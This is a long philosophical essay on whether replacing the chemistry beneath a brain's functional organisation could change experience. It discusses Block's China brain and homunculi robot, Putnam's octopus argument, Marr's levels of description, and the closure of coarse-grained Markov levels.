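# Does experience depend on the chemistry beneath the computation? The quantitative-versus-qualitative objection to functionalism

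## What does functionalism claim, and what is the objection?

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a state counts as a pain, a belief or a wish because of its causal relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states, whatever it is made of. If the view also covers experience, meaning what it is like to be in a state, then two systems with the same causal organisation have the same experience, even if only one is made of nerve cells.

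The quantitative-versus-qualitative objection targets that last claim. It holds that the physics and chemistry of a brain differ in kind, not only in scale, from whatever a functional description captures. If so, replacing the low-level parts could change the experience even if the organisation above them stayed the same. The objection has no single canonical paper. It combines arguments by the philosophers Ned Block, Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and John Searle, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and others, who do not all argue for the same conclusion.

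### Pain as a role

Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, explains the view with a deliberately silly theory of pain. Sitting on a tack causes pain, and pain causes anxiety and makes people say "ouch". A functionalist turns this theory into a definition by putting variables in place of the words for mental states:

*x* is in pain if and only if there are states P and Q such that sitting on a tack causes P, P causes both Q and saying "ouch", and *x* is in P.

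Without the words "pain" and "anxiety", what remains is a pattern of causes and effects connected to the outside world only by the tack and the "ouch". This pattern is the role, and the physical mechanism that fills it in a given creature, such as some activity among nerve cells, is the realizer. A serious theory would need a much longer list of causes and effects. *Multiple Realizability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes tissue damage among the causes of pain, and its effects include the belief that one is in pain, the desire for relief, crying out and nursing the injured part.

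Block also describes a machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. It has two states. In the first, a 1 makes it utter "Odd" and move to the second; in the second, a 1 makes it utter "Even" and move back. There is nothing more to being in the first state than this, so gears or a circuit could fill the role. But whatever fills it must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it never receives. A bucket of water can't do this, even if somebody shouts "one" at it twice and labels its condition at the first shout as the first state and its condition at the second shout as the second. Similarly, a replacement part in a brain has to match what the original would have done with other inputs, not only what it did.

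### Putnam's octopus

Functionalism displaced the view that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. The best-known argument against that view comes from Hilary Putnam's *The nature of mental states* (1975), first published in 1967 under another title. Putnam argued that the brain-state theorist would have to find one physical-chemical state that an organism's brain is in if and only if the organism is in pain. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs would all have to be capable of that state (octopuses, he wrote, "certainly feel pain"), and no creature incapable of pain could be capable of it. Any life elsewhere in the universe that feels pain would have to be capable of it too.

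He called this an ambitious hypothesis but did not rule it out. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have nearly the same structure although they evolved from different kinds of cells, so evolution might conceivably have arrived at one chemistry of pain everywhere. The hypothesis is even more ambitious because the theory covers every psychological state. If mammals and octopuses shared even one state, such as hunger, but its chemistry differed between them, the theory would be false.

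Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled the organism as a probabilistic automaton, a machine whose table gives the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of state and sensory input. His positive argument starts from the observation that people recognise hunger or pain in other species by behaviour. Similar behaviour is some reason to suspect similar functional organisation and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details.

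A single physical system satisfies many machine tables at once, so Putnam defined functional organisation only relative to a chosen description. Two systems can therefore be functional duplicates at one level of detail and differ at a finer one. A claim that two systems have the same organisation is meaningless unless it specifies the level, which matters a great deal for the objection.

The octopus example is evidence against the view that all pain shares a single chemical state, but it is much weaker evidence against the view that chemistry matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, David Lewis answered Putnam in 1969 by comparing the case to a lottery, which has only one winning number each week, though the number changes from week to week. Similarly, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. The feel of human pain might then still depend on human chemistry.

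### Two narrower claims, and one stronger one

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computations is sufficient for experience, whatever carries them out. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, warn against confusing it with functionalism in general. A biological functionalist can agree that pain is a role and insist that the role includes acting on hormones and on the body's regulation of itself, which is more than processing data. In their account the computational view rests on three claims that one can dispute separately:

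- The dynamics of the brain that matter are computable in principle.
- A simulation of them is feasible on hardware that somebody could build.
- Such a simulation preserves the organisation on which mental states depend.

The objection bears mainly on the third.

The phrase "the right computations" is also ambiguous. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that it can mean the right mapping from inputs to outputs or the right procedure for getting from one to the other. For example, two programs that sort a list by different methods compute the same mapping by different procedures. A computational functionalist who thinks only the mapping matters would treat them as equivalent, but one who thinks the procedure matters would not.

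Arguments about functionalism often confuse two claims about materials. Multiple realizability is the claim that more than one kind of mechanism can fill a given role. Substrate independence is the stronger claim that any material will do, provided the organisation is right. Chandaria and colleagues stress that evidence for the first is not by itself evidence for the second, and the standard examples support them. An octopus brain has a very different layout from a mammal's, but it too consists of nerve cells that signal with electricity and chemicals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science offers the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Both structures are also made of nerve cells, so neither comparison provides evidence about silicon.

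Even the weaker claim has critics. Experimenters once redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and the animals could still see to some extent. This looks like one function realized by two kinds of mechanism. According to the Open Encyclopedia, sceptics reply that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. So the case may show only one kind of mechanism, growing in an unusual place.

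### The parts of a brain

The objection is about the physical processes beneath a functional description, which in the brain include the electrical activity of neurons, or nerve cells. A neuron's membrane separates fluids with different concentrations of ions (electrically charged atoms), chiefly sodium, potassium and calcium. Proteins in the membrane called ion channels open and close to let particular ions through. When enough channels open together, the voltage across the membrane changes sharply for about a thousandth of a second. This change, called a spike or action potential, travels along the cell's output fibre.

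Neurons meet at synapses. At most synapses in a human brain, a spike causes the first cell to release a neurotransmitter, a chemical that drifts across a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the second cell. The receptors open ion channels, directly or through further chemical steps, which makes a new spike more or less likely. Chandaria and colleagues note that this chemical medium supports diffuse, graded and long-lasting signals alongside the all-or-nothing spikes. Glia, the other main cells of the nervous system, insulate the fibres, help to feed the neurons and clear used transmitter from synapses. They also respond to chemical signals.

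A description that records only which neurons spike, and when, leaves most of this out. It contains no calcium, no receptors and no glia.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the objection runs as follows.

1. Functionalists hold that a system's organisation, at some level of description, fixes its experience.
2. What happens below that level is not merely more of the same; it is of a different kind.
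3. Replacing the lower parts while keeping the organisation therefore changes something that the description omits.
4. Experience may depend on what the description omits.
5. So keeping the organisation does not guarantee the same experience.

Godfrey-Smith and Seth both offer support for step 2. As Campero and colleagues summarize him, Godfrey-Smith stresses interactions and oscillating waves in the brain that go far beyond the network of connections between neurons. Seth argues that bodily regulation runs through every level of biology, so a mind cannot be cleanly separated from its substrate the way software can from hardware. For step 4, Searle held that experience needs the specific causal powers of neural tissue, and that running the same algorithm on other hardware would not supply them. Block gives a more cautious version of this step.

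Cao's argument fits less neatly, because a functionalist could accept all of it. She argues that what a neuron does depends so closely on its material, as a matter of natural law, that nobody could replace it with a silicon part and keep the organisation. If she is right, the replacement described in step 3 never happens, which would seriously undermine substrate independence. But her argument leaves open that organisation fixes experience, and adds only that very few materials can have that organisation.

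The argument depends mainly on step 4. Step 1 describes the target, and step 3 is close to trivial if the swap is possible at all, because a part with a different chemistry differs in something. Step 2 is open to dispute, but even if true it would give the objector little support. Block's example of a functional concept is the carburettor, which is whatever mixes fuel and air in an engine. The crystal structure of brass is very different from the mixing of fuel and air, and a mechanic who replaces a brass part with an aluminium one changes a good deal that the word "carburettor" leaves out, but the result is still a carburettor. Step 4 amounts to the claim that experience might differ from carburettors in this respect.

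Block's main reason for thinking so is that the look of red or the feel of a pain seems to belong to the state itself and not to its relations with other states. He imagines a vast army of people who together carry out the functional organisation of a human mind and steer a robot body, and he asks whether such an army could feel pain. Many readers find this hard to believe. Step 4 requires a case in which the feel changes while the role stays the same. The army would be such a case, since only the realizer changes, but the evidence is an intuition about a system nobody has met. Block also mentions lobotomy patients, who often report that their pains feel as they did before but no longer bother them. This evidence is testimony from real patients, but part of the role has gone and the feel has reportedly stayed, which is the reverse of what step 4 requires.

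Block's more recent argument, as Chandaria and colleagues report it, is probably the better one. In humans, the roles and the biological mechanisms that fill them always occur together, so we cannot tell from the human case whether experience depends on the roles, the mechanisms or both. The best-known attempt to separate them is David Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time. Until something does separate them, step 4 is a live possibility, but its "may" supports only the conclusion that functionalism about experience is unproven. To show that functionalism is false, an objector would have to establish that experience does depend on the omitted details.

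Even if experience depends on chemistry in this way, replacing the chemistry might change experience without eliminating it. A pain might feel duller, or red might look different. The stronger conclusion, that experience would vanish, requires the original chemistry to be necessary for having any experience at all. Campero and colleagues make a related distinction when they sort objections to experience in digital systems by strength. The objections range from the view that computation doesn't settle the matter, which leaves such experience possible, to the view that such experience is impossible. They place Cao, Godfrey-Smith and Seth in between, as giving reasons to think it unlikely.

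The word "scaling" can also mislead because it covers two different operations. One adds parts or speed, as when an engineer doubles the number of simple artificial neurons or runs them faster. A functionalist can agree that this never supplies chemistry that each unit lacks. The other describes the same brain in more detail, moving from average firing rates to the timing of each spike and then to the opening of each ion channel.

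The objection is harder to make when a description omits only some finer organisation, because a functionalist can write a finer description that includes it. The philosopher William Lycan proposed something like this, building much of human physiology into the theory to exclude cases like Block's army. Block answered that the theory would then also exclude intelligent Martians with a different physiology, however much they seemed to suffer. Functionalists can still add detail in this way, so the objector needs a difference that no gain in resolution would remove. Chandaria and colleagues doubt, in effect, that levels ever differ in that way. For them, describing a gas by its temperature and pressure is coarse-graining, which means describing the same system at lower resolution, and they expressly deny that the result is a different kind of description. If the levels of a brain are all related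 like that, step 2 fails. Step 4 could still hold, because the critical level, the coarsest one that leaves out nothing on which experience depends, might be lower than computational functionalists suppose.

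## When do two levels differ in kind and not only in scale?

Whether a brain's levels differ only in resolution depends on what a level is. Chandaria and colleagues define levels by reworking a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982 for describing any system that processes information. Marr's computational level is what the system does, such as sorting a list of names. His algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, and his implementation level is the physical process that carries out the procedure, whether in a laptop or a person shuffling index cards. Marr's word "computational" is confusing here because most computational functionalists think experience depends on the procedure, which he placed at the algorithmic level.

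### Levels as maps

We can treat each level as a set of possible states. The implementation level has a separate state for every arrangement of the physical parts. A map *g* sends each physical state to the algorithmic state it implements, and a map *h* sends each algorithmic state to the function its procedure computes. Both maps are many-to-one. Countless arrangements of electrons implement the same step of the same sorting procedure, and several sorting procedures compute the same function. Grouping detailed states in this way is called coarse-graining.

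Mental properties supervene on physical properties if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference, and the same relation can hold between any two levels. Algorithmic states supervene on physical states because *g* assigns each physical state to exactly one algorithmic state, so two systems in the same physical state must be in the same algorithmic state. But two systems can be at the same step of a procedure and differ physically. The grouping therefore also implies multiple realizability, in the modest sense that many detailed states correspond to one coarse state.

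Experience supervenes on a level if a system's state at that level determines its experience. The critical level is the coarsest level on which experience supervenes. Two systems that match at any coarser level could still differ in experience, while any finer level includes differences that have no bearing on experience. Analytic behaviourists, who define mental states by behaviour alone, put the critical level at Marr's computational level. Computational functionalists put it at the algorithmic level, and biological naturalists, who think experience depends on biological properties, put it at the implementation level. Chandaria and colleagues admit that a single critical level is an idealisation, because a theory may set conditions at several levels. In that case, they treat the finest level the theory needs as the critical one.

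A many-to-one map from a lower level to a higher one can remove a whole kind of information as well as fine detail, so two levels of the same system can differ in more than scale. Shrinking a colour photograph from a million pixels to a thousand and converting it to black and white are both coarse-grainings in the mathematical sense, because each groups many detailed pictures under one coarser picture. But sharpening the black-and-white photograph would not bring back the colours. Similarly, timing spikes more precisely would not turn a record of which neurons spike, and when, into a measurement of calcium.

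Chandaria and colleagues allow for differences in kind when they split Marr's implementation level into three. They say that some steps between their levels describe the same system at lower resolution, while others narrow what counts as the system, for example by leaving out its environment. They distinguish the levels by the "qualitatively distinct kind of property" available at each. So their remark about the temperature and pressure of a gas does not refute step 2 of the objection. Coarse-graining guarantees that the lower level determines the upper one, but the two levels can still have different types of property.

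### A four-state example

Some coarse levels also have laws of their own. A level is closed if its present state is enough to predict its next state, or the probability of each possible next state, and finer detail would not improve the prediction.

A hypothetical cell has four detailed states. It is quiet in a1 and a2, which differ chemically, and active in b1 and b2. A coarse description records only whether the cell is quiet (A) or active (B). The table gives the probability that a quiet cell becomes active at the next step, under two assumptions about the chemistry.

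| Coarse level | From a1 | From a2 | From an even mixture | After a replacement that leaves only a1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Not closed | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.1 |

If a1 and a2 both have a 0.2 probability of becoming active, the chemistry makes no difference to when the cell becomes active. For the whole coarse level to be closed, b1 and b2 must also have the same probability of going quiet again. If the probabilities are instead 0.1 for a1 and 0.6 for a2, an even mixture gives 0.35, but only while the mixture stays even. A replacement part that can only be in a1 lowers the probability to 0.1, although the coarse description of a quiet cell has not changed.

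*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) develops the general theory of closed levels. The simplest case is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. A grouping of its detailed states is closed if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each other group, wherever in that group they land. The mathematicians John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell proved that the coarse process, which tracks only the groups, is itself a Markov chain from every starting mixture if and only if the groups pass this test (restated in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, 2026). If the groups fail, the coarse process may still be a Markov chain from some starting mixtures.

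A level can therefore look closed when it isn't. Suppose the cell with probabilities 0.1 and 0.6 reshuffles its chemistry at every step, so that a quiet cell is equally likely to be in a1 or a2. An observer who recorded only activity would see quiet cells become active with probability 0.35, whatever had happened before, and would have no reason to suspect that the chemistry mattered. Rosas and colleagues give an extreme case in which one detailed state in each group always leads to A and the other always leads to B. If the detailed states are equally likely at the start, the coarse record looks like tosses of a fair coin, but anyone who could see the detailed states would predict every outcome.

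Neuroscientists might likewise watch healthy brains for years and find a reliable law that predicts later spikes from earlier ones, even though the law holds only because normal chemistry keeps the mixture steady. Replacing parts of the brain could change the mixture. So evidence that a level is closed has to cover the states a replacement would produce as well as the usual ones.

Sometimes the coarse record does reveal the hidden chemistry. Suppose instead that the cell keeps its detailed state while it stays quiet. A cell that has been quiet for a while is then probably in a1, since most cells in a2 would already have become active. If the cell is equally likely to start in a1 or a2, the probability that it becomes active, given that it is still quiet, falls from 0.35 at the first step to about 0.25 at the second and 0.18 at the third. Treating a1 and a2 as separate states would explain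 this pattern. An engineer could then reproduce the pattern with any part that had two quiet states and the right probabilities, whatever its chemistry.

### How closed is closed enough?

Closure comes in degrees. Rosas and colleagues define it by the number of bits that a system's detailed history adds to a prediction of its coarse future once its coarse history is known. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) At a closed level, this number is zero. Suppose the system is equally likely to be in a1 or a2, and the probability of one of two coarse outcomes is 0.1 from a1 and 0.6 from a2. The uncertainty about the next step is then 0.93 bits, and knowing the detailed state removes 0.21 of them. If the probabilities were 0.19 and 0.21, knowing the detailed state would remove less than a thousandth of a bit.

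This definition is somewhat less strict because it allows the coarse history as well as the present coarse state. Suppose a cell cycles from a1 to a2 to b1 to b2 and back to a1. Knowing that it is quiet now does not settle what comes next, but knowing its last two coarse states does, so Rosas and colleagues count the level as closed. They also prove that a level closed for prediction is closed for control, which means that adjusting finer details would not let anyone control it better. That conclusion holds for a real system only if the detailed description includes everything that makes a difference, which is a lot to assume about a brain.

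*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) defines another measure, the closure defect, as the largest error of a coarse law over a chosen class of detailed states. A law that gives every quiet cell a probability of 0.35 is wrong by 0.25 for both a1 and a2. But if the class includes only even mixtures of a1 and a2, the same law has no defect. An approximate law can still be reliable. In *Quantitative coarse-graining of Markov chains*, Hilder and Sharma (2022) derive limits on how far such a law can deviate from the true behaviour.

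Most ways of grouping states don't produce a closed level, and Rosas and colleagues call the Markov-chain version of closure "the exception and not the rule". But several standard models have closed levels. In one, *n* gas molecules occupy two connected chambers, and at each step a random molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If the left chamber holds *z* molecules, the number there falls by one with probability *qz*/*n*, whichever molecules they are. The count is closed even though it doesn't record which molecules are in which chamber.

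The example closest to the brain is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory built from on-off neurons. Each neuron's chance of switching on depends only on how closely the network's current activity matches each stored memory. Those degrees of match form a closed level, so one can follow how they change without tracking individual neurons. The example is weak evidence about real memory, because the model's neurons have no chemistry that could interfere.

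### Three meanings of "different in kind"

Objectors who call the chemistry different in kind may mean only that the upper level is not closed, so that nobody could predict the spikes without also tracking the chemistry. This is an empirical claim and may well be true of brains. But "different in kind" is an odd phrase for it, because a finer description can remove the problem, as it did when a1 and a2 became separate states. Those two states might differ only in amount, with slightly more of some ion in one than in the other. If the upper level is not closed, the functionalist has a reason to describe the system in more detail, but no reason yet to think that any of the detail cannot be described functionally.

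"Differ in kind" can also mean that the lower level has types of property that the upper level lacks. For example, a brain has chemical concentrations and electric fields, which a list of its spikes does not include. Chandaria and colleagues similarly treat something as a separate level only if the next coarser level cannot express its properties. Campero and colleagues point out that computational organisation is abstract and largely independent of its medium, whereas physical systems also have causal and structural properties that are not multiply realizable. If experience depends on properties like these, it depends on more than computation.

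A property found only at the lower level may still be irrelevant, as brass is to how a carburettor functions. A count of gas molecules omits their identities, yet the count is closed, meaning that its later values can be predicted without them. A functionalist can also add the missing properties to the theory, as Lycan proposed to do with physiology, because a concentration of calcium has causes and effects that a detailed functional role could include.

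On the most radical reading, the realizer has an intrinsic nature beyond what it does, which chemistry does not describe. Campero and colleagues imagine someone who claims that a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being would have no experience, because experience depends on the intrinsic nature of carbon. They think this claim fits better with panpsychism, the view that experience or something like it is a basic feature of matter, than with most biological views. A defender of biology is more likely to say that carbon is a better building material, since its bonds are stronger and it oxidizes to gases, while silicon oxidizes to a solid. That argument is still about roles, because forming strong bonds and producing gaseous waste are things that carbon does.

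Only a hidden nature would be a difference in kind that remained however detailed the functional description became. But it is also the hardest difference to find evidence for, because instruments respond to what things do. A functionalist can in principle include any measurable difference in a more detailed role, so it is hard to see how anybody could measure a difference that no role could capture.

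The objector needs to show much less to challenge computational functionalism. If experience depends on a role that only real ions moving charge can fill, then carrying out a computation is not sufficient for experience. The missing types of property are therefore a serious problem for computational functionalism but a much smaller one for functionalism in general.

### New laws at larger scales

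The physicist Philip Anderson argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that a difference in scale can become a difference in kind. In his view, knowing the fundamental laws of physics does not enable anyone to reconstruct the rest of the world from them. New laws and concepts appear at each larger scale, so biology is not just applied chemistry, and psychology is not just applied biology. One of his examples was ammonia, a small molecule that turns itself inside out, like an umbrella in the wind, about thirty billion times a second. A much larger molecule, such as a sugar, does not invert, so it stays left-handed or right-handed, even though the same underlying laws govern both molecules and favour neither hand.

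Anderson's argument undermines any simple contrast between quantitative and qualitative differences, because adding more of the same parts can produce new properties. But it gives the objection little direct support. In his examples the new properties appear at the larger scale, while the objector needs something at the smaller scale that a larger-scale description leaves out. If psychology has its own laws, that is if anything encouraging for functionalists, who can hope that the same laws would hold in a system with different chemistry.

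That hope requires closure, which differs from novelty. *Emergence (2025)*, a survey of the idea across physics, biology, sociology and computer science, finds it unclear how the closure conditions of Rosas and colleagues relate to novelty. The number of molecules in a gas, for example, is closed but not novel.

### Did evolution separate software from hardware?

In the LessWrong post *Is the mind a program?*, EuanMcLean (2024) disputes the claim that a practical computer could reproduce a person's experience by simulating the brain at some coarse level. Such a level would have to be simple enough to run, closed, and detailed enough to encode the whole experience. EuanMcLean argues that evolution had no reason to give the brain a closed level of software.

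Computers separate software from hardware because people want to run the same program on different machines. Brains never download programs, so they had no need to evolve this separation. It would also have used more energy. EuanMcLean says that computers with a closer fit between hardware and software can be 10,000 times as efficient as ordinary processors. Evolution also works by making small changes to whatever already exists, so new mechanisms end up entangled with the older chemical ones.

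A level can be closed even if the system can't run interchangeable software, which weakens the point about downloading programs. In the discussion under *Is the mind a program?*, Steven Byrnes gave the example of a grandfather clock, whose second hand reliably moves sixty times as fast as its minute hand despite noise in the pendulum and friction in the works. Nobody can install a different program on the clock, yet its hands follow a rule that doesn't depend on those details.

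Rosas and colleagues also suggest that evolution might have selected for closed levels because they make it easier for an organism to control itself. Animals can act on large-scale quantities much more easily than on individual molecules, just as it is easier to warm a glass of water than to redirect one molecule in it, and control is easier still if those quantities respond reliably to one another. This is a reason to expect some closed levels in living things, but it does not show that spikes form one. I think entanglement is the better part of the evolutionary argument, since a level could be useful without being closed.

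Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that exact closure is impossible for almost any interesting system, including computers. His own laptop had a wiring problem that affected its behaviour but that no abstract model would include. EuanMcLean agreed that closure comes in degrees, but maintained that the brain has less of it than people might expect. Rafael Harth wanted evidence that some mechanism beyond spiking plays a major computational role, since leaving out some of the chemistry might only remove a source of error. EuanMcLean replied that each candidate is doubtful by itself, but that with so many candidates, one of them probably matters. That may be right, but one or two important mechanisms would only require a somewhat finer description. The evolutionary argument works only if there are so many that no practical description could include them all.

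Byrnes also objected to making exact prediction of a person's thoughts the standard of success. If his room were 20.1°C instead of 20°C, tiny differences in neurotransmitter release would eventually change his train of thought, but he would still be himself and have the same kind of experience. Failing to predict an exact train of thought is therefore poor evidence that experience depends on the omitted details.

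When both probabilities in the four-state cell are 0.2, the cell is unpredictable, but the coarse level is still closed because the odds are the same in a1 and a2. Closure fails only when the hidden chemical state changes the odds. A small change might be harmless for most purposes, but nobody knows how large it would have to be to affect experience.

### A closed level can still miss experience

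Even perfect closure would not identify the critical level, which is the coarsest one that retains everything experience depends on. A single system can have many closed levels at once, and they can't all be the critical one, so EuanMcLean is right to list closure and encoding experience as separate conditions. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker moving at random over a network of clusters. The cluster it occupies forms a closed level, and so does the size of that cluster. A source of pure noise attached to a system is also closed, since nothing helps to predict it. So is the useless description that puts every state into one group.

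The critical level might not be closed. The pixels on a television screen fix the current picture, but nobody could reliably predict the next frame from them. Similarly, the spikes in a brain might fix what somebody feels now, even if the chemistry helps determine which spikes come next. Replacing the chemistry would then change experience only by changing the spikes.

Conversely, a level can be closed and still leave out what matters. The program running on a laptop may be closed, but it does not determine how warm the laptop gets, which depends on the hardware. Experience may be more like the result of a calculation or more like the warmth, and we cannot find out which by measuring closure, because closure concerns only what one can predict. If the spikes in a brain formed a closed level that determined everything the person said, a change in the chemistry beneath it could still make a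 pain feel different, even though the person would describe it in the same words.

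## Does it matter which level is replaced?

Measuring closure can't locate the critical level, so philosophers have mostly looked for it by imagining replacements. *Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978) describes two. The first keeps a person's functional organisation and replaces everything beneath it, while the second keeps everything down to the atoms and replaces only the elementary particles. Block doubts that the first system has any experience but thinks a person would lose nothing in the second change, so he has to explain why the level matters.

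### A robot run by little men

The thought experiment in which an army of people steers a robot has two versions. In the smaller one, the robot looks like you from outside but has a hollow head. Inside, nerves from its sense organs switch on lights, and buttons work the nerves that move its body. A card on a bulletin board shows the current state of a machine table that describes you. Homunculi, or little men, watch the card and the lights, and each is responsible for one entry in the table. For example, one man waits until the card shows G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

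In the larger version, the billion people of China do this work for an hour, using two-way radios and satellites that display the current state. An hour is enough because a system's organisation includes how it would respond to inputs it never receives. A flood on the Yangtze would wreck the simulation, but Block compares this to a bomb in a computer. Whoever describes a system decides what counts as its inputs, and Block counts only nerve signals in the artificial body.

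Suppose pain is identical to some state S of the machine table. The Chinese system can enter S. If the system has no experience, it can be in S without feeling pain, so pain is not S. Any doubt that the system has experience is therefore also a doubt that pain is S. Block calls this the Absent Qualia Argument, where "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.

One objection is that the system would be too slow. Ordinary events would be over before it detected them, and nobody could hold a conversation or play bridge with it. Block answers that we might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only in time-lapse films, and who could understand ours only in slowed-down films. If speed does matter, he appeals instead to homunculi who work at normal speed, and his argument requires only that they be possible in principle.

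That is enough to threaten the claim that pain and S are identical. It is less of a threat to the view that organisation gives rise to experience by a law of nature, since what is possible in principle may still break the laws of nature.

### Putnam's ban on minded parts

Putnam anticipated this problem when he proposed that pain is a functional state. He stipulated that no organism capable of pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of functional organisation pain requires, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single subject of pain.

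Block looks for a reading of the rule that would exclude his robot without excluding people. If the rule applies only when every part has a mind, it doesn't exclude the robot, because the robot's mechanical body is mindless. If one part with a mind is enough, the rule excludes pregnant women and people with sentient parasites. The most promising version excludes systems in which parts with minds play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

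Block argues against this version by describing a distant region of space where matter is infinitely divisible and some people are much smaller than electrons. They build ships the size of our elementary particles and fly them to mimic the particles' behaviour, with generators to reproduce the radiation. Together the ships form "oxygen" and "carbon" with the usual physical and chemical properties. You settle there without knowing this, eat the local plants and breathe the local air. Bodies constantly exchange molecules with their surroundings, so within a few years you consist mainly of tiny ships. Their crews play a crucial role in your organisation, but Block thinks you would be no less capable of thinking or feeling pain.

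Putnam could rewrite the rule to allow the ships and still exclude the robot. Block thinks this would be ad hoc, and he expects further counterexamples. One involves patients whose surgeons treated their epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerves connecting the two halves of the brain. Observations of these patients suggest that each half has the organisation of a sentient being. If so, Putnam's rule might exclude almost everybody. This example concerns real brains, but it depends on a disputable interpretation of the patients' behaviour.

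### What separates the robot from the colonist

Block rejects the obvious explanation that the robot seems mindless because its parts have too much mental life of their own. The little men may get bored or look for ways to get more time off, but the crews of the ships have just as much mental life.

Block explains our different intuitions about the two cases by the level at which each differs from us. No technique of psychology or neurophysiology would reveal any change in the colonist, because only the microphysics is different. The robot, however, has no neurons in its head, and its machine table might reproduce your reactions through processes quite unlike human psychology. Block concludes that our intuitions depend partly on the view, which he calls "not unreasonable", that our mental states require our psychology, our neurophysiology, or both.

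Another difference between the cases is that the little men are trying to simulate you and the crews are not, but he thinks giving the crews that aim would change little. He also thinks it matters little that the colonist is you, or that the change is gradual. He asks readers to imagine instead that their spouse has been made of the ships since birth.

The diagnosis leaves open whether psychology or neurophysiology is responsible. We can't tell from the robot, because it may lack both, but Block describes two other systems that help separate them.

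| What the little people do | Human psychological processes | Organisation of the neurons | Chemistry of the synapses | Block's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each handles one entry in a machine table | Perhaps lost | Lost | Lost | Doubtful that it has a mind, and especially that it has experience |
| Each performs one basic psychological operation | Kept | Lost | Lost | It has some mental states, such as memories, but experience is doubtful |
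| Each simulates one neuron | Kept | Kept, in the abstract | Lost | Intuition "seems to founder" |
| Crews fly ships that copy particles | Kept | Kept | Kept | Nothing is lost |

A basic psychological operation might be producing the next item on a list or checking whether two items match. Block compares these operations to a computer's most basic instructions. A program explains how the computer multiplies, but explaining how it adds 1 takes a wiring diagram. The same program can run on valves or transistors. Psychology may be able to explain what remembering is, so a system that performs the same psychological operations as you do could remember things. But Block thinks nothing in psychology explains experience. He tentatively suggests that experience depends on the "physiological or physico-chemical nature" of our information processing and not on the flow of information itself. This is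 the closest the paper comes to the objection that replacing the chemistry could change experience.

The best test of that suggestion is the system in which each little man simulates one neuron, because it keeps the neurons' organisation but replaces their chemistry. Block mentions it only in a note, and it is the one case about which he has no clear intuition. In the textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson use a similar system as their main version of the China example. Each citizen does the job of one neuron by telephone, dialling certain numbers when certain others ring. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson report that many people have a strong intuition that this system lacks mental states like ours. So intuitions conflict or are unclear when neurons are replaced, which is where the objection most depends on them.

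### Why stop at the synapse?

If Block is right about the colonist, some low-level replacements are harmless. For the objection to hold, experience would then have to depend on something below the flow of information, but not on anything below the chemistry of the synapse.

Block puts the lower limit there because scientists understand the basic electrochemical mechanisms of the synapse fairly well. As far as anyone knows, he says, changes that leave those mechanisms alone affect neither the operation of the brain nor the mind. The colonist's brain operates as before by stipulation, because the ships do whatever particles do. But no one has tested whether a change like this one would leave the mind unaffected. People's bodies replace their molecules all the time, but with molecules made of the same ordinary particles.

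Perhaps the claim about the mind is supposed to follow from the claim about the brain, on the principle that whatever doesn't change the brain's operation doesn't change experience either. But that principle also applies to synapses. Suppose an artificial synapse had different chemistry but would pass on the same signals in every circumstance. If the brain's operation consists of what neurons do to one another, the artificial synapse doesn't change it, and experience should stay the same, as a functionalist would say. To avoid this conclusion, the objector has to count the chemistry itself as part of the brain's operation, and then explain why the chemistry counts but the insides of an electron do not.

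The boundaries between sciences don't explain much, since it would be surprising if experience depended on them. Block's diagnosis relies on what psychologists and neurophysiologists could detect with their techniques, but he also observes that branches of science often merge and split. His example is the liquidity of water, which turned out to need an explanation from subatomic physics rather than chemistry.

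A better reason is that drugs acting on synapses can change how people feel, whereas no known change below that level affects feeling without also affecting the chemistry. But such drugs usually also change what the neurons do, so their effects are what we would expect if the chemistry mattered only because of the signals it produces.

Block has since defended a related distinction between computations and the biological mechanisms that carry them out. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post on that later work, replies that whatever fills a role also has a causal role at a lower level. On this view, the dispute is about which level of functions is crucial. The colonist fits this description well, since the ships can replace electrons only because they do what electrons do.

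Anyone who agrees with Block about the colonist has conceded a lot to functionalism. The colonist's "carbon" has a very different inner nature from ordinary carbon, yet Block thinks the pain is unaffected. This suggests that what matters about carbon is what it does. Experience might still require everything that happens in a synapse, but functionalists could accommodate that by describing the functional role in more detail. Someone who thinks the hidden nature of carbon matters would have to disagree with Block and say that the colonist's pains might change or disappear as the ships replaced ordinary carbon.

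### How reliable are the intuitions?

Block admits that intuitions about which things have minds are especially suspect, because no physical mechanism seems a likely place to find experience, and a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely than a group of little men. But he argues that we know brains can have experience, because we have brains and we have experience. He also argues that the little men's system was designed to imitate us, so the best explanation of its screams is its design rather than pain.

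Both points are fair, but neither is evidence that chemistry matters. We can't tell from our own case whether experience depends on the tissue or on its organisation, because we have both. The point about design removes one reason to believe that the robot feels pain, but that isn't a reason to believe that it doesn't.

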